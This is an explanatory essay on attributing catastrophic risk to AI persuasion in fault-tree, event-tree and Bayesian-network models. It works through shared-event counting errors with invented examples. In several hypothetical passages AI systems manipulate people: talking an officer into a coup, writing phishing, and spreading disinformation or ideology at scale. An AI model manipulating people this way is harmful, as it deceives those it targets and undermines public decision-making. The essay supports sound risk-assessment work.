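# Attributing risk to persuasion in multi-step models of AI catastrophe

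## How catastrophe models break a disaster into steps

Analysts of catastrophic AI risk try to estimate how likely AI systems are to cause, or help people cause, very large-scale harm, such as a man-made epidemic, a long power outage or an accidental war. These events have not happened, so analysts cannot calculate their probabilities from historical records. Instead, they usually split a disaster into smaller steps, estimate each step separately and combine the estimates. Engineers developed this technique for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, and researchers are now adapting it to AI.

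Persuasion is awkward to place in such a model because it can supply a step in several disasters that analysts usually model separately. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, and it includes manipulation, which works by deception or by exploiting weaknesses. An AI system that is good at it could help a terrorist recruit an accomplice, a hacker persuade an employee to reveal a password, or someone convince a government that an attack is under way. Some analysts also list persuasion as a danger of its own. How much of the total risk is attributed to it therefore depends considerably on how the modellers structure their calculations.

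### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to two American risk consultants. A risk analysis, wrote Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each possible mishap then becomes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

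R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

One line of the table for a power grid might list a week-long regional blackout, its chance of happening in a given year, and the deaths and losses it would cause.

People often define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". Multiplication makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to the certainty of one death, so an analyst who reports only the product loses the difference that made the catastrophe worth studying. For Kaplan and Garrick, probability measures a state of knowledge. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as that a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce number 632 or lower. A person can have that degree of confidence about an event that has never occurred.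 The probabilities in an AI catastrophe model need some interpretation of this kind to be meaningful.

Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick added an "other" category with its own probability. In a footnote, they also required the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event falls into more than one. This is hard to do when a single AI capability can contribute to several disasters, two of which might happen in the same year.

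### Fault trees and event trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of the two standard diagrams. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains that a fault tree starts from one disaster, the top event, and traces it back through logical gates to the events that could produce it. Choosing the top event takes some judgement, because the analysis becomes unmanageable if the event is too general and covers only a small part of the system if it is too specific.

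Two gates do nearly all the work. Below an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough. The handbook's example is a valve that is stuck closed, because of a hardware failure, a human error or a test in progress. Below an AND gate, every input has to occur: a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if the first diesel generator, the second diesel generator and the battery all fail. Each gate has a rule for combining probabilities, here for two events A and B:

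P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The OR rule subtracts the probability that both events happen because addition counts it twice. For rare, independent events this overlap is tiny, and engineers often skip the subtraction, knowing that their answer will be slightly high. Mistakes with the AND rule can be much larger. If A and B are independent, the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. But if B always happens when A does, the probability of both is P(A), which may be many times the product. For example, a single flood can disable two backup generators in the same basement. Vesely and colleagues therefore tell analysts to write such a dependence into the event itself, as "input B given the occurrence of A".

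A finished tree can run to many pages, so analysts reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events sufficient to cause the top event. In the handbook's simplest case, two pumps side by side push water through a single valve into a reactor, and either pump can do the job alone. The top event is that no water arrives. It happens if the valve fails closed (C), or if pump 1 (A) and pump 2 (B) both fail:

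T = C + A·B

where the plus sign stands for "or" and the dot for "and". The minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}. The valve and pump 1 together would also stop the water, but that pair is not minimal, because the valve is enough without the pump. Every fault tree has exactly one finite list of minimal cut sets, and an analyst finds it by Boolean algebra, which also clears away repeated mentions of the same event.

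The list of minimal cut sets is useful even before anyone assigns probabilities. In a longer example from the handbook, an electrical control system stops a pump before it can burst a pressure tank. The tree reduces to five minimal cut sets. Two of these contain only one event each, a defect in the tank in one and the failure of a particular relay in the other. Vesely and colleagues identify the relay as the leading contributor and note that replacing it with a pair of relays would make the system considerably safer.

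A fault tree covers a single top event and includes only the causes that the analyst finds credible. A team analyzing three disasters draws three trees, and the method does not require anyone to notice when the same event appears in all of them.

Event trees instead work forward from an initiating event, which in the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree* is some challenge to the plant's operation. The tree then forks at each system that could respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, until every sequence ends in a safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. The probability of one route is the probability of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the route, given the branches before it. In practice analysts combine the two diagrams, using an event tree for the order of events and a fault tree to estimate how likely each safety system is to fail.

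*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fault tree and an event tree for AI. The top event of the fault tree is a disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. Beneath it are convincing personalised fakes, human overseers who fail to spot them, targeting that reaches persuadable voters, and platforms that amplify the material. The event tree begins when a developer releases, without enough safeguards, a model that can create highly convincing phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over access). It then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

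The phishing sequence is a pathway, an ordered series of steps from a capability to a harm. Persuasion is its first step, but in the election tree it is one of several inputs near the bottom. The two diagrams have no box in common, but a model that wrote more convincingly would probably raise the risk estimates in both.

### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They loosely expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards.

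Touzet and colleagues call AI capabilities sources of risk and criticise published risk estimates that do little more than measure them. Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which they score many AI systems. For example, a benchmark might record how often a model's messages change readers' minds. A high score is evidence about the model's ability to persuade, but not about who wants to use it, whom they would target, what defences the target has or how much damage would follow. The risk depends on all of these, so a benchmark score is an input to a risk model, which outputs a probability together with an amount of harm.

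A formula from Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite, shows how much lies between the two:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

A benchmark is mainly evidence about the first factor. Two systems with the same score can pose quite different risks if one is closely monitored and the other can be downloaded by anyone.

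Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they can test a model before its release. Murray and colleagues use them for these reasons, and because too few incident reports involve AI to support much statistical analysis. Trials that compare people working with and without AI assistance give richer evidence, but they cost more and go out of date with each new model.

### Two ways of modelling AI risk

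The method of Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, builds one model per scenario. The modellers first choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In the second step they break each scenario into four factors, which multiply:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

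The third factor is itself a chain of steps, all of which must succeed for an attempt to succeed. In the third step of the method, the modellers estimate all these quantities for a world without AI assistance, which serves as the baseline. Fourth, they pick indicators, at present mostly benchmarks, that could show how much a given AI system changes each quantity. Fifth, they ask experts how indicator scores relate to the quantities, with questions roughly like "If this is the hardest coding task the model can do, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could write this malware?" The increase in risk over the baseline that the AI system causes is called the uplift. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total for each draw, which gives a spread of possible harms.

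SaferAI and its partners have tried this on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, with steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Nine human experts estimated the uplift for one model, and the team also tried using language models as experts to produce estimates at scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. None of the four factors dominated. AI appeared to increase both the number and the quality of attacks, and the stages with the most uplift included initial access, where the catalogue places phishing. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right given how widely the experts differed on the number of attackers and attempts.

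Persuasion has no factor of its own in this scheme. A model that writes better phishing messages may raise three factors of the same product: the chance that an attempt succeeds, the number of attempts each gang makes, and the number of attackers, by drawing in people who could not have written a plausible message before. Under the SaferAI method, modellers should avoid double counting (entering the same event or harm more than once in a calculation) by leaving out any step whose ways of failing repeat those of an earlier step. But this rule applies within one scenario and does not cover a capability that several scenarios share.

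The other approach comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. Most company safety policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a framework requires safeguards or a halt. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that such thresholds treat a model as safe below the line and dangerous above it, without giving likelihoods or an orderly way to take in new evidence. They propose setting thresholds on probabilities of harm and calculating those probabilities with a Bayesian network.

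A Bayesian network is a diagram of nodes and arrows. Each node is a variable with a few possible states, whose probabilities add up to one; a node for the quality of AI-written attack code might include the state "expert-level". An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. When new evidence arrives, such as a test in which a model does much better than its predecessor, the analyst enters it at one node and an algorithm recalculates the probabilities at all the others. Jackson and colleagues mention the persuasiveness of a model's outputs as a possible input to such a network, and they use phishing as their case study. Defences can have nodes too, so the same network can show to what extent improved email filtering offsets better phishing.

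These networks become complex because each node needs a probability for every combination of its inputs' states. A node with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 sets of figures, most of which modelers would have to guess. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

Murray and colleagues also store each of their scenarios as a Bayesian network, so the two approaches differ mainly in what the modeller puts first, which is either a detailed attack from beginning to end or the web of causes around a threshold that a regulator cares about. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, members of both teams report on a workshop where 22 experts reached no consensus on which structure suits which kind of risk, and expected the field to need several models. The report also acknowledges that most current models treat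 their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified because a system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at others.

### Three disasters and one persuader

An invented example shows where persuasion causes trouble. Three disasters each require a persuader skilled enough for the plot. In a biological attack, the persuader recruits an insider; in an attack on a power grid, the persuader tricks an employee of the grid operator; and in a military crisis, the persuader convinces officials of a threat that does not exist. Event S is the availability of such a persuader, with an illustrative probability of 0.2.

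The three disasters also require separate sets of other steps, A1, A2 and A3, such as the laboratory work for the biological attack. Each set has a probability of 0.05 and is independent of the others and of S. Each disaster is then a small fault tree with one AND gate and one minimal cut set.

| Disaster | Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | {S, A1} | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
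| Attack on a power grid | {S, A2} | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Military crisis | {S, A3} | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

S is a shared event, which means it appears in several trees. If a good enough persuader is available, it is available to all three plots.

Persuasion's share of the total risk can't be measured by how much risk disappears when persuasion is removed. Removing persuasion (S) would prevent all three disasters, including the biological attack, which has a probability of 0.01. Removing the laboratory work (A1) would also prevent the biological attack, so this method would attribute the full 0.01 to each step. The two shares would add up to 0.02, twice the risk of the attack.

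## Three roles persuasion can play in a catastrophe

In the invented example, persuasion is a necessary step in every disaster. Writers on AI risk also give it two other roles. Some treat mass manipulation as a catastrophe in itself, and others see persuasive technology as a background condition that makes many disasters more likely or worse.

Mass manipulation is a harm in itself if it would count as a disaster even without further consequences, for example if one group gained lasting control over what most of a population believes. Persuasion is an enabling step if another disaster depends on it, as a cyberattack may depend on persuading an employee to give away a password. It is a risk factor if it makes several disasters more likely or more severe without being one itself. Each role belongs in a different place in a model and requires a different estimate.

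| Role | Place in the model | What the analyst estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in itself | Top event | Probability of the manipulation and the damage it does | A disinformation campaign destabilises an election |
| Enabling step | An event lower in a fault tree, or a stage in an event tree | Probability that the step succeeds, given the steps before it | A fraudulent message gets an attacker into a power company |
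| Risk factor | Usually no box; it changes figures entered elsewhere | Total risk with the factor as it is, and with the factor at its lowest | Widespread distrust slows the response to an epidemic |

### How the gates decide what persuasion contributes

The two diagrams from Touzet and colleagues show two of these roles. In their election tree, the manipulation is itself the disaster, while in their phishing sequence the deception matters only because of what it leads to.

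The election tree also shows how much depends on the gates. Touzet and colleagues join its four causes, the fakes (F), the failure of oversight (O), the targeting (T) and the amplification (M), with one AND and two ORs, and leave out the brackets. By the usual convention AND binds first, which gives

top event = F·O + T + M

On this reading, targeting alone would destabilise the election, without any fakes for the voters to see. What they have in mind is more probably

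top event = F·O·(T + M)

which has the minimal cut sets {F, O, T} and {F, O, M}. Now the fakes are in every cut set, and the campaign fails without them. The tree is only a sketch in a summary table, with no probabilities, so the missing brackets do no harm there. But anyone who wanted to know how far the risk depends on a model's ability to produce convincing material would get very different answers from the two formulas.

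Every election campaign tries to change minds, so an analyst who makes manipulation the top event also has to define what would count as destabilising an election, such as a disputed result or a government that cannot take office. Without that definition, nobody could tell whether the event had happened, so nobody could estimate its probability.

### Ord's account of risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea of a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord took the idea from research on the global burden of disease. Health researchers divide illness by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much illness of all kinds would disappear if nobody smoked.

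Existential risk allows the same two ways of dividing the total, as Ord explained in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview from March 2020. Asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI are separate threats, each of which could destroy humanity's potential directly. A war between great powers might not do that, but it would make countries cooperate less and build more weapons. Ord's test is to imagine a button that removes the chance of such a war for the coming century, and to ask how far the total risk would fall. Written as a formula, with X for an existential catastrophe and *f* for the factor:

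contribution of *f* = P(X, given *f* at its present level) − P(X, given *f* at its lowest level)

Ord put the total risk over the century at about one in six and guessed that removing great-power war would cut it by a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points (one in 60). Ord guessed that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Each figure assumes that only one factor is removed and the others remain. Ord also warned that such contributions need not add up to the total, because they overlap.

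How much a risk factor matters depends heavily on which risks it affects. Ord was sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two rare disasters have to coincide. If each has a one in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. A moderate strain on governments that slightly raised the biggest risks could matter far more. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, so a factor that raised it by a tenth would add about one percentage point. Doubling the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic, which he puts at around one in 10,000, would add only a hundredth of a point. If persuasion is a risk factor in Ord's sense, the effects to look for are therefore small increases in the largest risks.

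The invented example can show how a factor adds to the risk without appearing in the tree. Its military crisis has a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, where 0.2 is the probability for the persuader (S) and 0.05 is the probability for the other steps (A3). Suppose that A3 includes officials failing to check the false report in time, and that this failure is more likely in a country where nobody trusts the press or the intelligence services. If A3 has an illustrative probability of 0.04 with a healthy information system, the probability of the crisis at the lowest level of distrust is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. Distrust therefore contributes 0.01 − 0.008 = 0.002, although the only minimal cut set is still {S, A3}.

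The formula's lowest level is awkward for persuasion itself. It is easy to imagine a century without great-power war, but one without persuasion would have no public health campaigns or peace negotiations, and might well be more dangerous than the present century. It is more useful to compare against the baseline, a world in which people still persuade each other but without help from AI systems.

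### The case that AI persuasion is a risk factor

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives the fullest argument about persuasion in particular. Barnes argues that ideologies compete for followers, and those that press their members to recruit others and indoctrinate their children tend to grow. Their growth is limited today because some children come to disagree with their parents and false ideas are somewhat harder to spread. Highly persuasive AI systems would remove many of these obstacles. People would then have a reason to avoid any source that a rival's AI might have influenced. In the extreme case, society would split into isolated ideological camps or settle into stable authoritarianism, and either would make it worse at reflecting on its mistakes and handling dangerous technology.

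Persuasion has two roles in this story. It could lead to stable authoritarianism, which could be a top event, and to poor handling of dangerous technology, which is a risk factor for other disasters. Barnes was unsure whether to treat powerful persuasion as its own threat, as an example of the alignment problem (the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend), or as a background change in the world. The post's two guesses about the size of the problem reflect this uncertainty. Barnes guessed that persuasion, counted separately from alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a problem as the standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals of their own. Barnes also guessed that about a quarter of the scenarios resembling alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion. The guesses are compatible because the first leaves out the overlap between the two problems.

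The evidence for the early part of the chain was mixed, as Barnes acknowledged. Political canvassing appeared to have small effects, and studies of propaganda typically found shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share. Only about 5% of Americans changed the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. Barnes replied that these methods spend very little time on each person, whereas friends and partners, who have years, probably influence people much more. An AI companion could supply that time. Barnes gave a 30% chance that a companion with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner would become possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-term strategic planning. The chance was 15% for a system that could get a forewarned stranger to trust it over every other source. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and gave no estimate for the last link, from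 a badly informed society to a mishandled technology, although the argument for persuasion as a risk factor depends on it.

One commenter on the post thought much less dramatic changes would be enough. If AI made censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubled the effect of propaganda, the ideologies with access to these tools would spread and harden even without irresistible chatbots. This scenario fits the definition of a risk factor better, since it has no single event to put at the top of a tree. But the commenter admitted to having only a simple model of how ideologies spread.

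In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) start from the response to a crisis rather than its cause. A democracy needs reliable information to coordinate action against a pandemic or climate change, so on their account a damaged information system can make an epidemic worse without having started it. They use "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes that supply reliable information. The threats they describe include competition for attention, which rewards striking claims over true ones; closed communities that reject any challenge to their views; and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

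COVID-19 is the real case behind much of this. False claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made it harder to coordinate a public response, according to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, an article from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which helped produce the report. The report itself uses hypothetical crises that its researchers worked through in workshops. Such exercises can show how bad information might delay a response, but not how often it would or how many people would die as a result. They also cover many pressures on public information, of which AI persuasion is only one.

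More recently, Seger's *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026) linked the problem to hyperrealistic fakes and falling trust in governments and news media. It lists election interference among the crises that require a coordinated response. Because interference often works by corrupting public information, that corruption can be both the crisis and a reason people handle it badly.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, drew a causal diagram linking current and near-term AI to established sources of existential risk, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Between them are AI's effects on cybersecurity, on social media and on relations among states, companies and citizens. Persuasion comes in mainly through social media. One arrow into social media represents deliberate disinformation, and another represents unintended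 effects such as filter bubbles, in which a feed shows people mostly what they already agree with. Further arrows run from social media to biological risk, environmental risk and poor political decisions in general. Polarised voters, for example, may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, so that laws against serious dangers stall.

They also describe the "liar's dividend", in which people can dismiss true and damaging evidence as fake because convincing fakes are common. In a military crisis, this could leave officials unable to trust genuine proof that no attack was under way, even if no fake had ever fooled them.

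The diagram has no numbers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a crude comparison by counting how many kinds of arrow leave each box and how many risks they reach, which makes relations between states look especially important. They call deductions of this kind "speculative at best", and the count would change if they had divided the boxes differently. The text names nuclear war among the dangers that a damaged information system could worsen, but the diagram has no arrow directly from social media to nuclear risk, so the false alarm in the invented example could affect that risk only indirectly. Much of the evidence also concerns algorithms that choose what people see, rather than AI systems that compose their own arguments.

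Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that other scholars regard threats to public information as an existential risk in their own right. Herbert Lin argued in 2019 that information warfare could produce a world where truth no longer has meaning. Lin thus treats this damage as a top event, while Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat it mainly as a multiplier of other risks.

### Three hard cases

A deceptive message tricks an employee at a power company into revealing a password. In a model of that one attack, the message is an enabling step. If the attackers could also have used a flaw in the company's software, an OR gate joins the two routes, and blocking the message would lower the risk without removing it. An analyst might instead model a whole year of attacks on power companies, hospitals and banks. An AI system that writes good phishing messages for anybody who asks makes all of these attacks more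 likely, so in that model it behaves like a risk factor.

Suppose that an AI system talks an army officer into joining a coup. The coup is the top event and the officer's consent is a step towards it. How much the step matters depends on how many officers could do the job. If the plot needs one particular commander, that commander's consent is in every minimal cut set. If it needs any three out of five, there are ten minimal cut sets, each containing the consent of three commanders, and the plot can succeed even if two refuse. Years of propaganda that taught the whole officer corps to despise elected governments would instead be a risk factor. It would make all five commanders easier to recruit, and could also make a massacre of protesters or an unauthorised attack on a neighbouring country more likely.

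The hardest case to classify is vaccine refusal during an engineered pandemic, when many people believe false stories about the vaccine. The same refusal plays a different role depending on how the analyst defines the fault tree's top event. If the top event is the release of the pathogen, refusal is not in the tree, because it happens afterwards and changes only the damage. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reason this way when they argue that quarantine, masks and mass vaccination all depend on public trust. If the top event is instead a pandemic that kills more than ten million people, and the pathogen could not kill that many in a well-vaccinated population, refusal is one of the events needed to reach the threshold. It then goes under an AND gate as an enabling step.

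An event's role therefore depends on which disaster the analyst puts at the top, and one event can have two roles at once. The destabilised election is the top event in Touzet and colleagues' tree, but it could also be a risk factor for war, by leaving a government too weak or too distrusted to manage a military crisis. An analyst can include both effects as long as the damage entered for the election excludes deaths in any war that follows, because the model of the war already includes them.

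### Whether anyone can estimate a risk factor

One objection is that "risk factor" is too loose a term to support an estimate. Ord had a similar worry, and told 80,000 Hours that the idea was dangerous. Better education probably lowers existential risk a little, as do many other things people already value, so anyone could relabel a favourite cause as work on catastrophe, which would draw attention away from specific, neglected dangers. Persuasion is especially easy to relabel this way because it plays some part in nearly everything people do together.

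Another objection is statistical. Medical researchers can call smoking a risk factor because they can compare the health of smokers and non-smokers. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post whose author works with genetic associations, points out that no similar comparison is possible for existential catastrophes, because none has happened.

The best reply is to break the factor down into pathways and estimate their steps, many of which are less extraordinary than the catastrophe at the end. The pseudonymous researcher poppinfresh did this for Ord's own example, great-power war, in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022). One pathway runs from the invention of new weapons to their use and a resulting catastrophe. Poppinfresh estimated it with and without a great-power war, which applies the comparison in Ord's formula one step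 at a time. Poppinfresh put the chance that someone uses the weapons, once they exist, at 30–70% with a war and 5–30% without one, and the chance that their use leads to an existential catastrophe at 0.5–25% with a war and 0.1–15% without. Across all the modelled pathways, the estimated risk of an existential disaster due to great-power war by 2100 was 1–2%, and more than 99% of that risk involved future weapons.

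That total is close to Ord's one in 60, but both are guesses, and poppinfresh expected some of the inputs to change by a factor of ten. Several academics who saw the model disliked it, partly because it lacked feedback loops such as new weapons making rival countries more afraid of each other. The model also leaves out the effect of international tension when no war breaks out. Tension reduces cooperation, but it may also lead countries to build better defences and adopt a wider variety of policies, and poppinfresh was too unsure of the net effect to model it.

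The reply therefore works only for effects with a traceable path, and some effects of AI persuasion are too diffuse to trace. For vaccine refusal, researchers can observe how many people refuse in ordinary outbreaks, test whether AI-written messages change that number, and calculate how many more infections would follow. An analyst could reasonably give a range for this contribution. Nobody has comparable observations for the route from polarised voters through stalled legislation to a mishandled technology, so a figure for it would be little more than a guess. Even for vaccines, the effect could go either way, because a health service could use the same AI system to persuade people to accept the vaccine.

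## Counting a shared step correctly in a fault tree

An analyst can place persuasion correctly in every fault tree and still calculate the wrong risk. The quickest way to calculate a tree is from the bottom up. The analyst calculates the probability at each of the lowest gates, uses the results as inputs to the gates above, and continues to the top event. At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each input does not happen and subtracts the product from one.

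Both rules assume that the inputs are independent, which fails when the same event appears in several places, because the gates above it then tend to occur together. The survey *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) gives an extreme case, in which both inputs to an AND gate are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The gate's probability must also be 0.1, but the bottom-up method gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

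When several outcomes depend on a shared event, they are more likely to happen together. For the same individual probabilities, this makes it less likely that at least one of them happens. An analyst who ignores the sharing will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one disaster among several, but underestimate the chance that a plot with several persuasion steps succeeds.

### One persuader and three disasters

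In the invented example, each disaster has a probability of 0.01, which is 0.2 for the shared persuader (S) times 0.05 for that disaster's other steps (A1, A2 or A3).

Adding the three probabilities gives 0.03. Treating the disasters as independent, as if each plot had to find its own persuader, gives 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297. But no disaster can happen without S, and if S occurs, each has a chance of 0.05. The correct probability of at least one disaster is therefore

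0.2 × (1 − 0.95³) = 0.0285

The sum is about 5% too high, which hardly matters when the inputs are rough guesses. The errors are much larger for several disasters in the same period.

| Outcome | Calculated as independent | Correct, with S shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one disaster | 0.0297 | 0.0285 |
| Two or more | 0.000298 | 0.00145 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.000025 |

Treating the disasters as independent underestimates the chance of two or more by a factor of about five, and the chance of all three by a factor of 25. If the biological attack has happened, a persuader must have been available, so the chance of the attack on the power grid is 0.05 rather than 0.01. This would matter to a government planning for emergencies, since hospitals already dealing with an epidemic would cope badly with a long blackout.

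The figure of 0.03 does have a correct use. It is the expected number of disasters, which counts a period with two disasters twice, and sharing a persuader does not change it. It is wrong only as the probability of at least one disaster. (Entering the same deaths under two headings of a risk register is a different mistake, which would make the expected harm wrong as well.)

The overestimate also grows with the number of plots. With thirty plots like these three, adding the probabilities would give 0.30 and treating the plots as independent would give 0.26, while the correct figure is 0.157. Both wrong answers are impossible because all the plots need the same persuader, who is available with probability 0.2, so the chance that at least one succeeds cannot be higher than 0.2.

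### One persuader used twice in the same plot

Suppose the attack on the power grid needs two deceptions. The persuader first tricks an employee into revealing a password, then convinces an operator in the control room to ignore an alarm. If each deception depends only on whether a good enough persuader is available, both steps are the same event, S. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the true probability that both succeed is 0.2. After including the plot's other steps (A2), the naive estimate is 0.002 and the correct one is 0.01.

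A third deception would reduce the naive estimate by another factor of five and leave the correct one unchanged. The naive estimate would therefore depend on how finely the modeller divided the plot, with the most detailed model giving the lowest risk.

The same mistake distorts estimates of uplift. Suppose, again for illustration, that S has a probability of 0.1 with human persuaders only and 0.2 with AI. AI then doubles the chance that both deceptions succeed, from 0.1 to 0.2. Naive multiplication gives a fourfold rise, from 0.01 to 0.04, so it overstates the relative increase in risk but understates the absolute increase (0.03 instead of 0.1).

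Engineers have the same problem with backup equipment. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, a computer can run on either of two processors, but both need the same power supply and at least two of the same three memory units. If every component has a 0.1 chance of failing, the bottom-up method gives a chance of about 0.045 that neither processor can run. The correct figure is about 0.134, because a failure of the power supply or the memory stops both. Two employees who must both be fooled are a similar kind of backup, and one sufficiently good persuader could fool both.

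### Reducing the tree before calculating

The usual remedy is to simplify the tree's logic before entering any probabilities. A slightly more complicated grid attack shows how. The attackers can get the password through persuasion (S) or a software flaw (V), and they can get past the alarm through persuasion (S) or by tampering with the alarm system (W). V and W are independent of S and of each other, and each has an illustrative probability of 0.1. Leaving aside the plot's other steps, the top event is

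T = (S + V)·(S + W)

where, as before, the plus sign stands for "or" and the dot for "and". The bottom-up method gives each bracket a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the whole a probability of 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.0784.

To reduce the expression, the analyst first multiplies out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra:

T = S·S + S·W + V·S + V·W

Two rules of Boolean algebra then remove the repetition. By the idempotent law, S·S = S, because requiring the same event twice is no different from requiring it once. By the law of absorption, S + S·W = S, because if S is enough by itself, the combination of S and W adds nothing. The term V·S disappears for the same reason, which leaves

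T = S + V·W

The minimal cut sets are {S} and {V, W}. Each event now appears only once, so the ordinary OR rule works:

P(T) = 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.208

This is more than two and a half times the bottom-up result. Even without the numbers, the reduced expression shows that persuasion alone can defeat both safeguards. This is hard to see in the original tree, where S is one of two options at each gate.

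The analyst has to do the reduction before the arithmetic, because once each bracket has been replaced with 0.28, the numbers don't show that the brackets share an event. According to an NRC guide, a fault tree can serve as a probability model when it is in non-redundant Boolean form. Vesely and colleagues describe how to reach that form by substituting either downwards from the top event or upwards from the lowest gates. Working upwards usually takes longer, but it gives the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event.

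### When the cut sets still overlap

Reduction does not always leave each event in a single place. In the three-disaster example, the event "at least one disaster" is

S·A1 + S·A2 + S·A3

These are already minimal cut sets, and all of them contain S. Vesely and colleagues warn that the formula for the probability of at least one of several independent events applies only if no two cut sets share a component.

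One solution is inclusion-exclusion, which extends the OR rule to more than two events. The analyst adds the probabilities of the cut sets, subtracts the probability of each pair occurring together, and adds back the probability of all three:

0.03 − 3 × 0.0005 + 0.000025 = 0.028525

The probability of a pair has to include S only once. For the first two disasters it is P(S·A1·A2) = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 would count S twice and repeat the mistake the formula is supposed to correct.

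Inclusion-exclusion needs seven terms for three cut sets and more than a million for twenty, which is another reason engineers often skip the subtractions. They call this shortcut the rare-event approximation. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's example with three memory units, it gives 0.03, close to the exact answer of 0.028. But for ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, it gives 1, while the true probability is about 0.65.

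Conditioning on the shared event is usually simpler. The analyst calculates the tree once on the assumption that S occurs and once on the assumption that it does not, and then weights the two results by the probability of each case:

P(T) = P(S) × P(T, given S) + P(not S) × P(T, given not S)

In the more complicated grid attack, success is certain if S occurs and otherwise requires both V and W, so the total probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. For the three disasters, it is 0.2 × 0.142625 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.028525. Vesely and colleagues present this rule as Shannon's method. The cases with and without S cannot both occur, so their probabilities add without correction for overlap.

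Conditioning also makes the experts' task easier, because they estimate how likely a plot would be to succeed with a capable persuader instead of how three plots' chances of success are related. But each additional shared event doubles the number of cases, so ten shared events need 1,024 cases.

A binary decision diagram keeps that number down. It applies conditioning to one event at a time and merges any branches that continue in the same way. For the three disasters, the diagram starts with S. If S does not occur, the branch ends in "no disaster". If it does, the next question is whether A1 occurs. A yes ends the branch in "disaster", while a no leads to the same question about A2, and then about A3. Three routes end in disaster:

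| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| S, then A1 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| S, not A1, then A2 | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0095 |
| S, not A1, not A2, then A3 | 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.009025 |
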